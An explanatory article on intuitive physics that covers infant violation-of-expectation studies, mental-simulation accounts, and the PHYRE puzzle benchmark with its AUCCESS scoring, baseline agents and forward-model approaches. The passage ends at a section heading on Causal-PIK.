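# Why AI agents struggle with intuitive physics, and how PHYRE, IntPhys and later benchmarks test it

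## What intuitive physics is and how a machine can be tested for it

Intuitive physics is people's fast, untaught grasp of how everyday objects behave. For example, people know that a glass pushed past the edge of a table will fall, that a ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists, and that one solid object cannot pass through another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people predict how things fall, slide, ooze, drape and crash without training in physics, though they make systematic mistakes. Psychologists have studied this ability for about half a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) became interested in it because a program needs some version of it to control a robot or plan any action among objects. They have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to measure how much of it a program has. In PHYRE, an agent (a program that chooses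 actions) solves puzzles by placing a ball in a simple two-dimensional world. In IntPhys, a model has to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

Solving textbook physics problems is a different skill, and AI models are now extremely good at it. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen language models the theory exam from the July 2026 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for top pre-university students. Six of the models scored 29.75 points out of 30. At the 2025 contest, which had a different exam, the best human theory score was 29.2 and a gold medal required 23.4 points. All fourteen models were released before the 2026 exam, though Zhao and colleagues caution that release dates alone do not prove that the problems were missing from the training data. Six of the fourteen received the exam's figures only as written descriptions. A model can therefore take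 the exam without seeing anything, and no question requires it to look at a leaning stack of plates and judge whether the stack will hold.

### What infants expect of hidden objects

The video tests for machines developed from experiments on babies. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid objects under a cloth and watched whether infants reached for them. Infants younger than about eight months did not, so he concluded that they did not yet understand that a hidden object continues to exist. But a baby might know where the object is and still be unable to coordinate the reach.

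Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that did not require infants to reach. They first showed each infant a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infant lost interest and looked away. Psychologists call this loss of interest habituation. Then they put a box behind the screen and showed two events. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going through the space that the box occupied. The researchers measured how long the infants looked at each event, and the infants looked reliably longer at the impossible one.

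The infants had already grown bored with the full swing. If only the screen's movement mattered, the shortened swing should have interested them more, so the result suggests that they kept the hidden box in mind. This method is called violation of expectation. The experimenter shows matched possible and impossible events and checks whether the impossible one causes more surprise. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the screen test to even younger babies.

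A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Possible versus impossible events*, presents the longer looking as proof that infants represent the unseen box. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) disputed this interpretation. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no box, a swing that stopped at the box, or a swing that seemed to pass through it. They then tested every infant on all three, plus a shortened swing with no box. They concluded that the infants looked according to what was new to them and what was familiar, which requires no knowledge of boxes or screens. A model may likewise react more strongly to an impossible video because it differs from the possible one in some other way, and only careful matching can rule that out.

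*Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes hidden-object studies as examining whether infants realise that an object out of sight still exists, keeps its properties and obeys the same physical rules as a visible one. Four principles recur in the machine tests. Permanence means objects do not appear or vanish for no reason. Continuity means they move along connected paths. Solidity means two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time, and shape constancy means an object does not spontaneously change shape. An experiment rarely isolates one of these principles. For example, to find the full swing of the drawbridge odd, an infant needs both permanence (the box is still there) and solidity (the screen cannot pass through it).

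Intuitive physics does not appear all at once in infants. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds objects that passed behind two narrow screens on a continuous or a discontinuous path, then measured how long they looked at displays of one object or two. The infants' looking times were consistent with the principle of continuity. When objects passed behind a single wide screen and stayed hidden for a time that did not match their speed, looking times gave no evidence that infants used the mismatch to judge whether they had seen one object or two. Infants become sensitive to changes of shape or colour later (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*). Psychologists still dispute how much of this knowledge is innate and how much infants learn from experience.

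### A rough simulation in the head

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) offers an influential account of what produces such expectations. It proposes that people have an "intuitive physics engine", analogous to the software that moves objects in video games. Such software is a simulator, which starts from the positions, speeds and masses of the objects and applies given physical rules repeatedly, once for each short time step. The mental version would be approximate, and it would be noisy because people cannot perceive exact positions or be sure what small forces are at work.

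To test this, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten randomly stacked blocks. Each person rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall, and saw every tower six times. The researchers then had a simulator make the same judgement. For each run they shifted the blocks by small random amounts (typically a fifth of a block's shorter side), added a random push about as strong as a light tap, and let the simulator compute what happened. The predicted judgement is the average over N runs:

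predicted judgement = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

where f₁ is the share of blocks that fell in the first run, and so on. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. With exact positions and no push, the same simulator's correlation with people dropped to 0.64.

People's answers matched the true outcome only 66% of the time. One tower helps to explain why. It stands, but almost any small shift would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable towers, and the noisy simulation produced the same wrong answer for the same reason.

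The account also fit people's answers to other questions. Without any new adjustment, the simulation predicted the direction in which people thought a tower would fall to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers. In another experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with these judgements when people weren't told the direction of the bump. The scatter in people's answers suggested that each judgement rested on only three to seven runs of a mental simulation.

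People might instead skip simulation and use a rule of thumb such as "if it's tall, it'll fall", which takes less computation but works only in a narrow range of cases. Battaglia and colleagues found that combinations of geometric features, such as the number, position and height of the blocks, predicted people's answers less well than simulation did in every experiment. This is good evidence against rules based on those features, but weaker evidence against rules in general. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* allows that rule-based reasoning could be just as flexible, provided the rules cover physical behaviour across many kinds of scene. Critics of the simulation theory also point to inconsistencies in people's judgements that a realistic simulation would not produce. Several recent accounts combine simulation with shortcuts.

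### Where people go wrong

People also make much cruder errors than misjudging a delicate tower. A ball dropped from a moving carrier keeps the carrier's forward speed, so it falls along a curve. Many people believe it drops straight down, a mistake that the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues studied in the 1980s. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table or fell from a moving model train. Preschool and kindergarten children generally predicted a straight drop in both cases.

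Such errors do not steadily decline with age. A ball that leaves a curved tube moves in a straight line, but many people draw a path that keeps curving. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) compared children aged 4 to 12 with college students on this problem. The youngest children did as well as the students, and the school-aged children did worse.

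But the errors depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. When adults watch an object drop from a moving carrier, the motion looks natural to them only if the object follows the correct curved path, according to *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*. People make mistakes when they can't see the motion and have to reason about it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* defends one explanation, which is that people have several systems of knowledge, some more accurate than others, and use whichever suits the task.

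In machine tests, a correct answer can therefore differ from a typical human one. A model that predicts that the delicate tower will stand is right, but its answer is unlike people's. A fair comparison needs human scores on the same material in the same format, because a person who errs on a sketch may do well on a video of the same event.

### Three ways to test a machine

Most of the systems tested are learned models, which contain many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. A simulator instead follows rules written by a programmer. A forward model is a learned model that, like a simulator, predicts the next states of a scene from its present state and sometimes a proposed action. It can predict further ahead by using its own predictions as new input, but small errors may then build up.

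One way to test a machine's intuitive physics is to let it act. The agent receives a scene and a goal and chooses an action, and a simulator computes the result. This kind of test comes closest to how people use intuitive physics, and a high score shows that what the agent has learned is useful in practice. But an agent with enough attempts may succeed by trial and error, so a good test has to count the attempts. A low score is even harder to interpret, because an agent can fail for many reasons that have little to do with physics.

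Another is to let the model judge a video, as the infants did. A model has no looking time, so researchers substitute a surprise score, a number for how far what the model observes departs from what it predicted. Smith and colleagues define it, for a model that works with probabilities, as

surprise at time t = −log p(frame t | all earlier frames)

and take the highest value in the video as the score for the whole. An event to which the model gave a probability of one half scores about 0.7 with natural logarithms, and an event with a probability of one in a hundred scores about 4.6. The model passes a pair if the impossible video gets the higher score. The chance level, meaning the score of random guessing, is 50% here. On 100 pairs a coin-flipper will usually land somewhere between 40 and 60, so a result of 55 says very little.

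This method can test a single principle and needs no action from the model, but it has the weakness that Bogartz and colleagues pointed out in infant studies. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2018) shows how to guard against it. In its version of the drawbridge test, a plank falls towards an object. The plank comes to rest on the object in the possible video and ends flat on the floor in the impossible one. A second pair reverses this. The plank falls in an empty scene, and it lies flat in the possible video but ends up propped on something that was not there before in the impossible one. Across the two pairs, a flat plank is right as often as it is wrong, so a model cannot tell from the final picture alone which video is impossible. The impossible change also happens out of view, so the model has to use the history of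 the scene. Even so, a model may detect that something has gone wrong without being able to use that knowledge to plan.

The remaining option is to have the model generate a video, from a written description or as the continuation of a clip, and check whether the objects in it behave properly. This makes the model's prediction visible and may reveal errors that no test designer thought of. The videos are hard to grade, however. A clip can have several physically sound continuations, so one that differs from the real footage is not necessarily wrong. Comparing videos pixel by pixel also penalises errors with large objects more than errors with small ones, as Piloto and colleagues note, although size has no such importance in physics. A human or another model therefore has to decide what counts as a violation.

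### Seeing, predicting and acting

A wrong answer has up to three possible causes. The system may have misread the scene, for example by placing a ball slightly too far to the left. It may have read the scene correctly but predicted the wrong outcome. Or, in a test that calls for action, it may have predicted well but searched badly among its possible actions. Battaglia and colleagues attribute human errors with the block towers largely to perception. In their account, the rules in the simulation are sound, but uncertainty about positions and small forces leads to wrong answers.

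Some systems are designed to keep these stages separate. ADEPT, built by Smith and colleagues, has a perception module that turns each image into a rough list of objects, each simplified to an ellipsoid or a thin slab. A separate module, based on a simulator, tracks the objects and predicts where they will go. Across eight scenarios from infant research, ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher surprise score 79% of the time, against 63% for the best of three networks without explicit objects. But in the longer version of the rotating-screen scenario, that network scored 84% and ADEPT 73%, though the margins of error overlap.

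Most learned models have no clear division between perceiving a scene, predicting what will happen and choosing an action, so an experimenter has to design tests that separate them. One test gives the model the true positions of the objects instead of an image. If its score then jumps, perception was the problem. Asking a model only to judge a video removes the choice of action. Giving an agent a perfect simulator removes the need to predict, so any remaining failures come from misreading the scene or from how it chooses actions.

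## PHYRE: solving a puzzle by placing one ball

PHYRE, short for "physical reasoning", tests intuitive physics by making a program act. Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues at Facebook (2019) describe 5,000 small puzzles in which the player adds one or two balls to a scene to make two objects touch. They kept the scenes as plain as they could while still requiring some physical reasoning. They judged agents by how few attempts each needed, and expected the learning methods of the day to struggle.

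### One move per attempt

Each puzzle takes place in a two-dimensional box seen from the side, with gravity and a little friction. The objects are rigid balls, bars, sticks and jars. Some never move, and the others fall, roll and collide. The same move on the same puzzle always has the same result.

In every puzzle, the goal is to make two particular objects touch for at least three seconds. The agent's only move is to place a red ball in the scene before anything starts to fall. It chooses the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and radius, and the radius also sets the ball's mass. If the ball would overlap another object or stick out of the box, the simulator rejects the move and does not count it as an attempt. Otherwise the simulation starts, and the agent cannot intervene.

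Rajani, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the simulator to collect solved puzzles in *ESPRIT*. They report that it computes 60 steps per second, that the two objects must stay in contact for 180 steps in a row, and that a run ends after at most 1,000 steps, or about 16 seconds. If the attempt fails, the world returns to its starting state and the agent may try again. The agent's only feedback is whether it succeeded and images of the run, which could help it correct its aim.

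In *PHYRE*, the August 2019 post that launched the benchmark, Meta AI's parent company (then called Facebook) says it allows only one move because in a long game it is hard to work out which of many moves led to a win.

The agent sees the scene as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each in one of seven colours. Green marks the object that has to touch the target. The target is blue if it can move and purple if it cannot. Grey objects can move and black ones cannot, and neither kind is part of the goal. Red marks the ball the agent adds, and the seventh colour is the background. The colours therefore show the agent the goal without language. The agent does not receive exact positions, speeds or masses, because a person could not read them off the scene either.

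### Three attempts at one puzzle

*Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how sensitive the puzzles are to the red ball's size and position. A green ball sits on a platform and has to end up touching a blue object. The first red ball is too small to knock the green ball off the platform, so the attempt fails and the world resets. A larger red ball knocks the green ball off and solves the puzzle. But when the red ball starts slightly further to the left, the attempt fails.

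A player who understands that the green ball must come off the platform has therefore solved only part of the problem. The player must also choose the red ball's size and position precisely, and a small error can grow as the objects collide. Rajani and colleagues counted an average of 54 collisions in each solved puzzle. Human annotators judged that about seven of these resulted from placing the red ball and were necessary for reaching the goal.

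Other puzzles need different solutions. In one that Rajani and colleagues describe, the red ball drops to the ground and serves as a ramp for the green ball, which lands on top of it and rolls off to the right over a short black wall. In another, from the launch post, the player transfers the contents of one cup into a lower one by rolling a ball into the upper cup so that it tips over. Gravity, collision and friction work the same way in all these puzzles, but a player who has only practised knocking things off platforms has no ready-made plan for the cup puzzle.

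### Templates and the two kinds of test

The puzzles come in two tiers. In PHYRE-B, the agent places one ball by choosing three numbers. In PHYRE-2B, it places two balls at once by choosing six numbers, and random choices succeed much less often. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the puzzles so that an agent choosing at random needs, on average, at most 10,000 attempts per puzzle in PHYRE-B and 100,000 in PHYRE-2B. They also required that fewer than half of the puzzles in any two-ball template be solvable with one ball.

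A template is a family of 100 puzzles with the same design and goal but different sizes, positions and angles. Each tier has 25 templates, or 2,500 puzzles. The puzzles in a template share a general strategy, but the designers tried to avoid a "master solution" that would work for nearly all of them. They checked this by trying a million random moves on each template and counting how many of its puzzles each move solved. Some moves still solved more than one puzzle in a template, and this happened more in the one-ball tier.

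They also required each puzzle to have a stable solution, meaning one that still works after the ball shifts by half a pixel in any direction. This rules out puzzles that can be solved only with a nearly exact placement, but some of the remaining ones are still very hard. Rajani and colleagues found solutions to 2,441 of the 2,500 one-ball puzzles and left out the other 59, which they thought might take more than 10,000 tries each.

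The templates allow two tests of how well an agent generalizes. In the within-template test, the agent trains on some puzzles from every template and is then tested on new puzzles from the same templates. In the cross-template test, it is tested only on templates left out of training. *DeepPHY* (2025), a later benchmark for models that take images and answer in text, reports that both tests use 1,600 puzzles for training, 400 for tuning and 500 for final testing. In the cross-template test, those 500 puzzles make up five complete templates. Since the choice of templates affects the result, Bakhtin and colleagues fixed ten divisions in advance and averaged over them.

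### The AUCCESS score

AUCCESS, the benchmark's score from 0 to 100, limits the reward for trial and error by giving more credit for early success. An agent gets up to 100 attempts per puzzle. Let s_k be the percentage of puzzles that it solves within k attempts. Then

AUCCESS = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)

w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k)

The weights shrink quickly. The first attempt carries 15% of the total weight, and the first ten together carry 52%.

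Suppose an agent solves every puzzle on attempt n. Its success percentage is 0 before attempt n and 100 from then on. When the weights are added up, most of the logarithms cancel, and the score becomes

AUCCESS = 100 × (1 − log n / log 101)

For n = 2, with natural logarithms, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.693 / 4.615) = 85.0. An agent that needs ten attempts for every puzzle scores 50.1.

The number 101 in the formula comes from the cap of 100 attempts. With a cap of 10 it becomes 11, and the scores change considerably:

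| Every puzzle solved on attempt | AUCCESS, cap of 100 | AUCCESS, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 50.1 | 4.0 |

The same performance can thus score 50 under one cap and 4 under the other, so scores under different caps cannot be compared directly. Agents that behave quite differently can also get similar scores under the same cap. An agent that solves half of the puzzles on the first attempt and never solves the rest scores 50, almost the same as one that solves all of them on the tenth attempt.

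### No simulator inside the agent

During training, an agent may use the simulator without limit. In the test, every valid run counts as an attempt. A programmer could get around this by putting a copy of the simulator inside the agent, letting it try thousands of balls uncounted, and having it submit only one that works. Since the simulated world has no randomness, that ball would also work in the real test, and the agent would get a perfect score without having learned anything.

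Bakhtin and colleagues think this violates the spirit of the benchmark. They also discourage solutions that combine learning with extensive hand-written rules specific to PHYRE. They allow and recommend learning a forward model. They expected it would be difficult to train a neural network to copy the simulator exactly, so an agent with such a model would have to cope with the model's prediction errors.

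The rule is a request to researchers, and its limits are unclear. Causal-PIK, an agent from 2025, tests its best few candidates in a noisy simulation of the puzzle before it acts. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) drops the rule in Interphyre, a benchmark built on PHYRE that gives language models tools for running simulations.

### What the first agents could do

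Bakhtin and colleagues tested five agents, which are now mainly a historical baseline. The simplest places balls at random. The memorising agent tries a fixed set of 10,000 random moves on the training puzzles and records what share of the puzzles each move solves. In the test, it tries the moves from most to least successful, without using the image. In the within-template test, it also uses each puzzle's template, ranking the moves separately for each one.

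The third agent is a deep Q-network, a type of neural network that had become known for playing Atari video games. In those games, it estimates the total reward a move will bring over the rest of the game. PHYRE allows only one move, so the network takes the starting image and a proposed ball and estimates the chance that the ball solves the puzzle. It trained on 100,000 random moves per puzzle, or about 200 million simulated attempts for 2,000 puzzles. Successful random moves are rare (about 0.3% in the two-ball tier), so the researchers gave it equal numbers of successes and failures. In the test, it scores 10,000 possible moves and tries them in order, starting with the highest-scoring.

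The other two agents are online versions of the memorising agent and the Q-network, which keep learning during the test. After each test puzzle, they use the results to update their rankings or their network.

| AUCCESS, cap of 100 | One ball, within | One ball, across | Two balls, within | Two balls, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorising | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
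| Memorising, online | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| Q-network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Q-network, online | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

The dashes are there because learning during the test brought no benefit within templates, so the online agents were equivalent to the ordinary ones. Oddly, the memorising agent did much worse than random guessing on one-ball puzzles within templates, even though it had ranked its moves on puzzles from the same templates.

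The Q-network's score of 77.6 within templates is slightly higher than an agent would get by solving every puzzle on its third attempt. Its score of 36.8 across templates is about what an agent would get by solving every puzzle on its eighteenth or nineteenth attempt. The Q-network solved 81.4% of puzzles within ten attempts in the first setting and 34.5% in the second.

The Q-network had good moves to choose from but could not tell them from the bad ones. Bakhtin and colleagues calculated that an agent with perfect knowledge of each move's outcome would solve every one-ball puzzle and 95% of the two-ball puzzles by ranking fewer than 100,000 moves. When the researchers gave the Q-network a longer list to rank, its score levelled off and sometimes fell. It tended to rate several nearly identical balls highly, so after one failure it often tried almost the same thing again.

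None of the five agents predicts how a scene will unfold or uses the images from a failed attempt to adjust its next attempt at the same puzzle. Bakhtin and colleagues identify both as areas for improvement. They also tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods that learn to choose a move directly, without ranking a list of moves, but training was so unstable that neither beat random guessing. Later agents did better. By 2023, the best scores on one-ball puzzles were 86 within templates and 56 across them (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, 2023).

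### Reading the drop across templates

The score of 77.6 does not by itself show that the network learned much physics, because a network can do well within templates by learning where the ball usually goes in each kind of scene. It has seen dozens of puzzles with the same layout and goal, and 100,000 attempts at each. The designers made sure that no single move solves a whole template, but a network can still learn how the right move shifts as a platform gets longer or a jar moves to the left.

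That knowledge helps little with a new layout, but a grasp of what happens when a heavy ball hits a light one or when a jar tips does carry over. The cross-template score is therefore the better measure of intuitive physics, and the 41-point drop suggests that much of the within-template score came from familiarity with the templates. Some of the network's knowledge did transfer, since 36.8 is still nearly three times the random score.

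The online network's score of 56.2 is harder to interpret, because the network starts with no experience of the test templates but learns from them during the test. To save computation, the researchers ran each online agent once, with up to 100 attempts per puzzle, and calculated the success percentages for smaller numbers of attempts from that same run. Even the network's success rate on first attempts therefore reflects learning from up to 100 attempts at each earlier puzzle. The 56.2 shows that the network can learn a new template fairly quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what the network had learned before the test.

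Critics have questioned whether the cross-template test is fair. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper (*PHYRE*, 2019), one reviewer objected that the researchers had not described which physics each template tests. If the training templates involve knocking and the test templates involve tipping, a low score may only mean that the agent had no chance to learn about tipping. Another reviewer wanted agents that predict what will happen, and agents that receive exact positions and speeds, to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. According to the NeurIPS summary, two of the three reviewers rated the paper slightly below the bar, though all three considered acceptance reasonable.

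Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to the splits in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*. The physical rules needed in the test may not occur in training, so a poor score may reflect an unlucky division of the templates. The scores for the ten divisions give this some support. The Q-network's cross-template score ranged from 19.0 to 46.5 depending on which templates were held out, while its within-template score stayed between 75.9 and 79.7. Part of that spread occurs because some templates are harder than others, since the random agent's cross-template score also varied, from 3.8 to 22.5.

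But the objection probably does not explain most of the drop. Xue and colleagues built a benchmark, Phy-Q, to avoid the problem. It uses the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds at pigs with a slingshot. Its 75 templates fall into 15 groups, and all the templates in a group can be solved with the same physical rule, such as rolling a round object into the target. Every test template requires a rule that the agent could have learned in training. The learning agents still did well on new puzzles from familiar templates and poorly on new templates, where they fell behind programs with hand-written strategies and far behind people. The result shows that a drop of this kind can occur even when the splits are fair, but it does not establish how much of PHYRE's drop is due to its splits, because the agents and the game were different.

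### Are the puzzles simple for people?

In the launch post, Meta AI called the puzzles "simple for humans but daunting for current AI techniques". The 2019 paper contains no human scores to back this up, and a conference reviewer suggested collecting some.

Six years later, Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested people on the puzzles in *Causal-PIK*. They recruited 50 adults in the United States through an online research platform. Each person read the instructions, experimented in a playground that showed how the objects behave, and solved one practice puzzle. They then played 25 one-ball puzzles, one from each template, in random order. For each puzzle, they had up to ten attempts to draw the ball with the mouse and watch the simulation. The physics and time limit matched the original benchmark. People spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each puzzle.

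The participants' AUCCESS score was 36.6. With a cap of ten attempts, a player who solved every puzzle on the fourth attempt would score 42.2, and one who always needed five attempts would score 32.9. A player who solved 37% of the puzzles on the first attempt and never solved the rest would score about the same as the participants. Either way, the puzzles were not easy, and Parés-Morlans and colleagues report that participants found them challenging.

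This 36.6 is not directly comparable to the Q-network's 36.8 across templates, because people had at most 10 attempts per puzzle and the network had 100. The success percentage can only rise with more attempts, so with 100 attempts the same people would have scored between 36.6 and 67.1. They would have reached 67.1 by solving every remaining puzzle on the eleventh attempt. The scores of both the ordinary and the online Q-network fall within that range.

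A comparison under the ten-attempt cap is more informative. With that cap, an agent's AUCCESS cannot exceed the percentage of puzzles it solves within ten attempts. The Q-network solved 34.5% across templates, so people scored at least slightly higher. The gap is too small to mean much, because both results vary by about ten points and the two groups of puzzles were not identical. People also had far less preparation, with a playground and one practice puzzle compared with the network's roughly 200 million simulated attempts. Within templates, the network would have scored at least 57 under the same cap, well above the human result, but people saw only one puzzle from each template and so could not benefit from familiarity with it.

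Xue and colleagues plausibly suggest that people did poorly because PHYRE requires dexterity as well as understanding. Even a player who knows the right rule usually needs several attempts to find the exact spot, as in the example where a slight shift to the left ruined a working solution. People do better on some related games. In *I-PHYRE* (2023), 46 people had five attempts at each of 40 physics games that required them to intervene at the right moments. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, but still had trouble when a game demanded precise timing.

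The launch post's claim may therefore hold for the idea behind a solution, which a person can often see at a glance, but it does not hold for carrying out that idea in very few attempts, which is what AUCCESS measures. An agent that beats the human score on PHYRE may aim better than people without being better at intuitive physics.

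## Agents that predict before they act

The Q-network, the strongest of PHYRE's first agents, estimates directly from a picture of the starting scene whether placing a ball will solve the puzzle. If people solve such puzzles by simulating them mentally, as Battaglia and colleagues proposed, an agent might do better with a forward model, which predicts how the objects will move. Since the physics is the same in every template, a good forward model should help most on new templates, where the Q-network did badly. Several groups have tested this idea since 2020, mostly on PHYRE's one-ball puzzles.

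### Predicting ten seconds ahead

Girdhar and colleagues built an agent from a forward model, a success classifier and a simple search. The forward model takes the starting picture, with the red ball already in it, and predicts the scene one second later. It feeds each prediction back in to predict the next second, for up to ten seconds. The success classifier takes the starting scene and the predictions and estimates the chance that the two target objects end up touching. In the best version, the classifier works from the forward model's latent space (its internal numerical description of the scene) instead of pictures. The search runs both networks on 1,000 random balls and ranks the balls, as the Q-network did.

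To measure what the predictions contribute, the researchers compared this agent with a version that classifies the starting picture alone. Within templates, prediction raised the AUCCESS score from 76.7 to 80.0. Across templates, the agent scored 40.7 without prediction and 40.3 with it. The gain within templates seems to come from prediction, because it disappeared when the researchers kept the same network but did not train it to match future frames.

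Prediction tended to help more on templates with more objects (a correlation of 0.6). The agent without prediction tended to score lower on these templates (−0.4). When a scene holds only a few objects, a network can probably learn directly which ball positions lead to success. More objects usually mean more collisions between the ball's release and the goal, so predicting them step by step can help.

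On unseen templates, the predicted motion looked realistic but was not accurate enough to distinguish a ball that works from one that narrowly misses. Girdhar and colleagues suspect that small errors build up. Even within templates, predicting more than about five seconds ahead helped little further. A forward model trained on a single template still failed to capture how three slightly different placements led to different results.

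Predicting images more accurately did not reliably produce a better agent. The researchers measured accuracy by how many pixels matched the simulator's output, ignoring objects that cannot move. Models that represent objects separately did best on this measure, but the agent that was best at solving puzzles used a model that generates the whole scene at once. When an object's position is uncertain, that model blurs the object across several places, which lowers its pixel accuracy. However, it predicts objects' final positions better than their paths, and the final positions matter more for the goal. The researchers could also train it jointly with the success classifier, which they could not easily do with the object-based models.

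### A forward model built around objects

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the predictions themselves in *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*. Some earlier models cut each object out of the image and processed the cut-out separately. A cut-out of a ball does not show the ramp underneath it, so these models have little chance of predicting where the ball will roll. The region proposal interaction network processes the whole image before extracting the part that belongs to each object, so each object's description includes its surroundings. To predict an object's next position and shape, the network adds up the estimated effects of all the other objects on it.

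On new puzzles from familiar templates, the network's squared error in object position was about a fifth of the best competing model's. The error still grew quickly with time, from an average of 1.31 thousandths over the five steps the network was trained on to 11.10 thousandths over the next five.

Qi and colleagues then added a success classifier and had the agent rank 10,000 preset balls. It scored 85.2 within templates and 42.2 across them, about eight and five points higher than the Q-network. The five-point gain is modest, since both agents' scores vary by seven to ten points with the choice of test templates. That gain may not all come from prediction, because the new network receives a rectangle marking each object's position, whereas the Q-network has to find the objects in the image.

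### Judging the starting picture alone

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, asked whether an agent needs to predict. They trained a general-purpose image classifier, pretrained on other images, to judge from the starting picture whether a ball would solve the puzzle. It scored 84.2 within templates and 56.3 across them, while they list 85.5 and 50.9 for the region proposal interaction network. The 50.9 is well above the 42.2 that Qi and colleagues report for the same design, perhaps because the test templates differed, so scores from the two papers should not be compared directly.

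An image classifier and an object-based forward model differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that prediction is useless. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with the same video classifier throughout, changing only the frames it received. These came either from the simulator, which showed what really happened, or from a learned forward model.

| Frames given to the classifier | AUCCESS within | AUCCESS across |
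|---|---|---|
| Starting picture only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| Starting picture and 3 true future frames | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| Starting picture and 7 true future frames | about 95 | about 95 |
| Starting picture and 3 predicted frames, both networks trained together | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Starting picture and 3 predicted frames, forward model trained first | 64.9 | 44.3 |

True frames helped a great deal and nearly closed the gap between familiar and new templates, but predicted frames hardly helped. Training the forward model first produced much more accurate frames but lower scores. Li and colleagues suggest that when the networks train together, the system can learn to judge from the starting picture and ignore the predicted frames. A classifier trained on the output of a finished forward model relies on the predicted frames, so errors in those frames lead to wrong judgments.

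The ceiling of about 95 is less impressive than it looks because the seven frames, taken one second apart, cover the first seven seconds of a run. By then the two target objects will often be touching, and the classifier only has to notice it. Girdhar and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their forward model with PHYRE's own simulator. Their classifier became nearly perfect within templates after about ten seconds of simulation. Both experiments show that the difficulty lies in prediction rather than in recognising success. Neither shows how accurate a forward model must be before it helps, a question that Li and colleagues leave open.

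PHYRE's training puzzles may also be too narrow to teach a forward model general physics. *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) describes a forward model that receives the objects' true properties instead of images, so its errors cannot come from misreading an image. The benchmark was still hard for this model, and the paper attributes this mainly to the scenes covering only a small share of possible interactions.

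### Virtual Tools: learning from a failed attempt

The agents described so far rank their candidate balls once and try them in order, so they learn nothing from a failed attempt. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied how people learn from failure. In their game, Virtual Tools, the player has to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three oddly shaped tools in a two-dimensional scene. As in PHYRE, the player makes only one move per attempt.

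The researchers asked 94 people to play 14 levels each from a set of 20, and let them move on from a level after two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and needed 4.5 attempts per level. Only 31% of people solved the hardest level. In a level with a see-saw, one player realised on the second attempt that the platform needed support before the ball could roll across it, then tried several ways of propping it up. Other players had the right idea at once and only had to adjust their aim.

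Allen and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update", which works as follows:

1. The model picks a movable object at random and considers placing a tool above or below it. This rules out the many placements that would touch nothing.
2. It runs the placement four times in a physics simulator that adds random noise to every collision. It then scores the placement by how close the red object came to the goal, compared with how close it would have come without any tool. If the object would have stayed 200 pixels away on its own, and the tool brings it within 50 pixels on average, the score is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.
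3. If the score is high enough, the model makes the move in the real game. If it has considered five placements without finding a good one, it tries the best of them.
4. It uses both simulated and real results to shift its later proposals towards tools and positions that did well. Now and then it returns to a random proposal so that it does not get stuck on one idea.

The model averaged 4.2 attempts per level, close to the human average of 4.5. Roughly the same levels were hard for both. Across levels, the model's success rates correlated with people's at 0.86, and its attempt counts correlated with theirs at 0.71.

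This supports the idea that people combine simulation with a good sense of what is worth simulating. But it provides little evidence about learned forward models, because the model was given a working physics engine with only noise added and never has to learn how objects move.

### Causal-PIK: comparing actions by their effects

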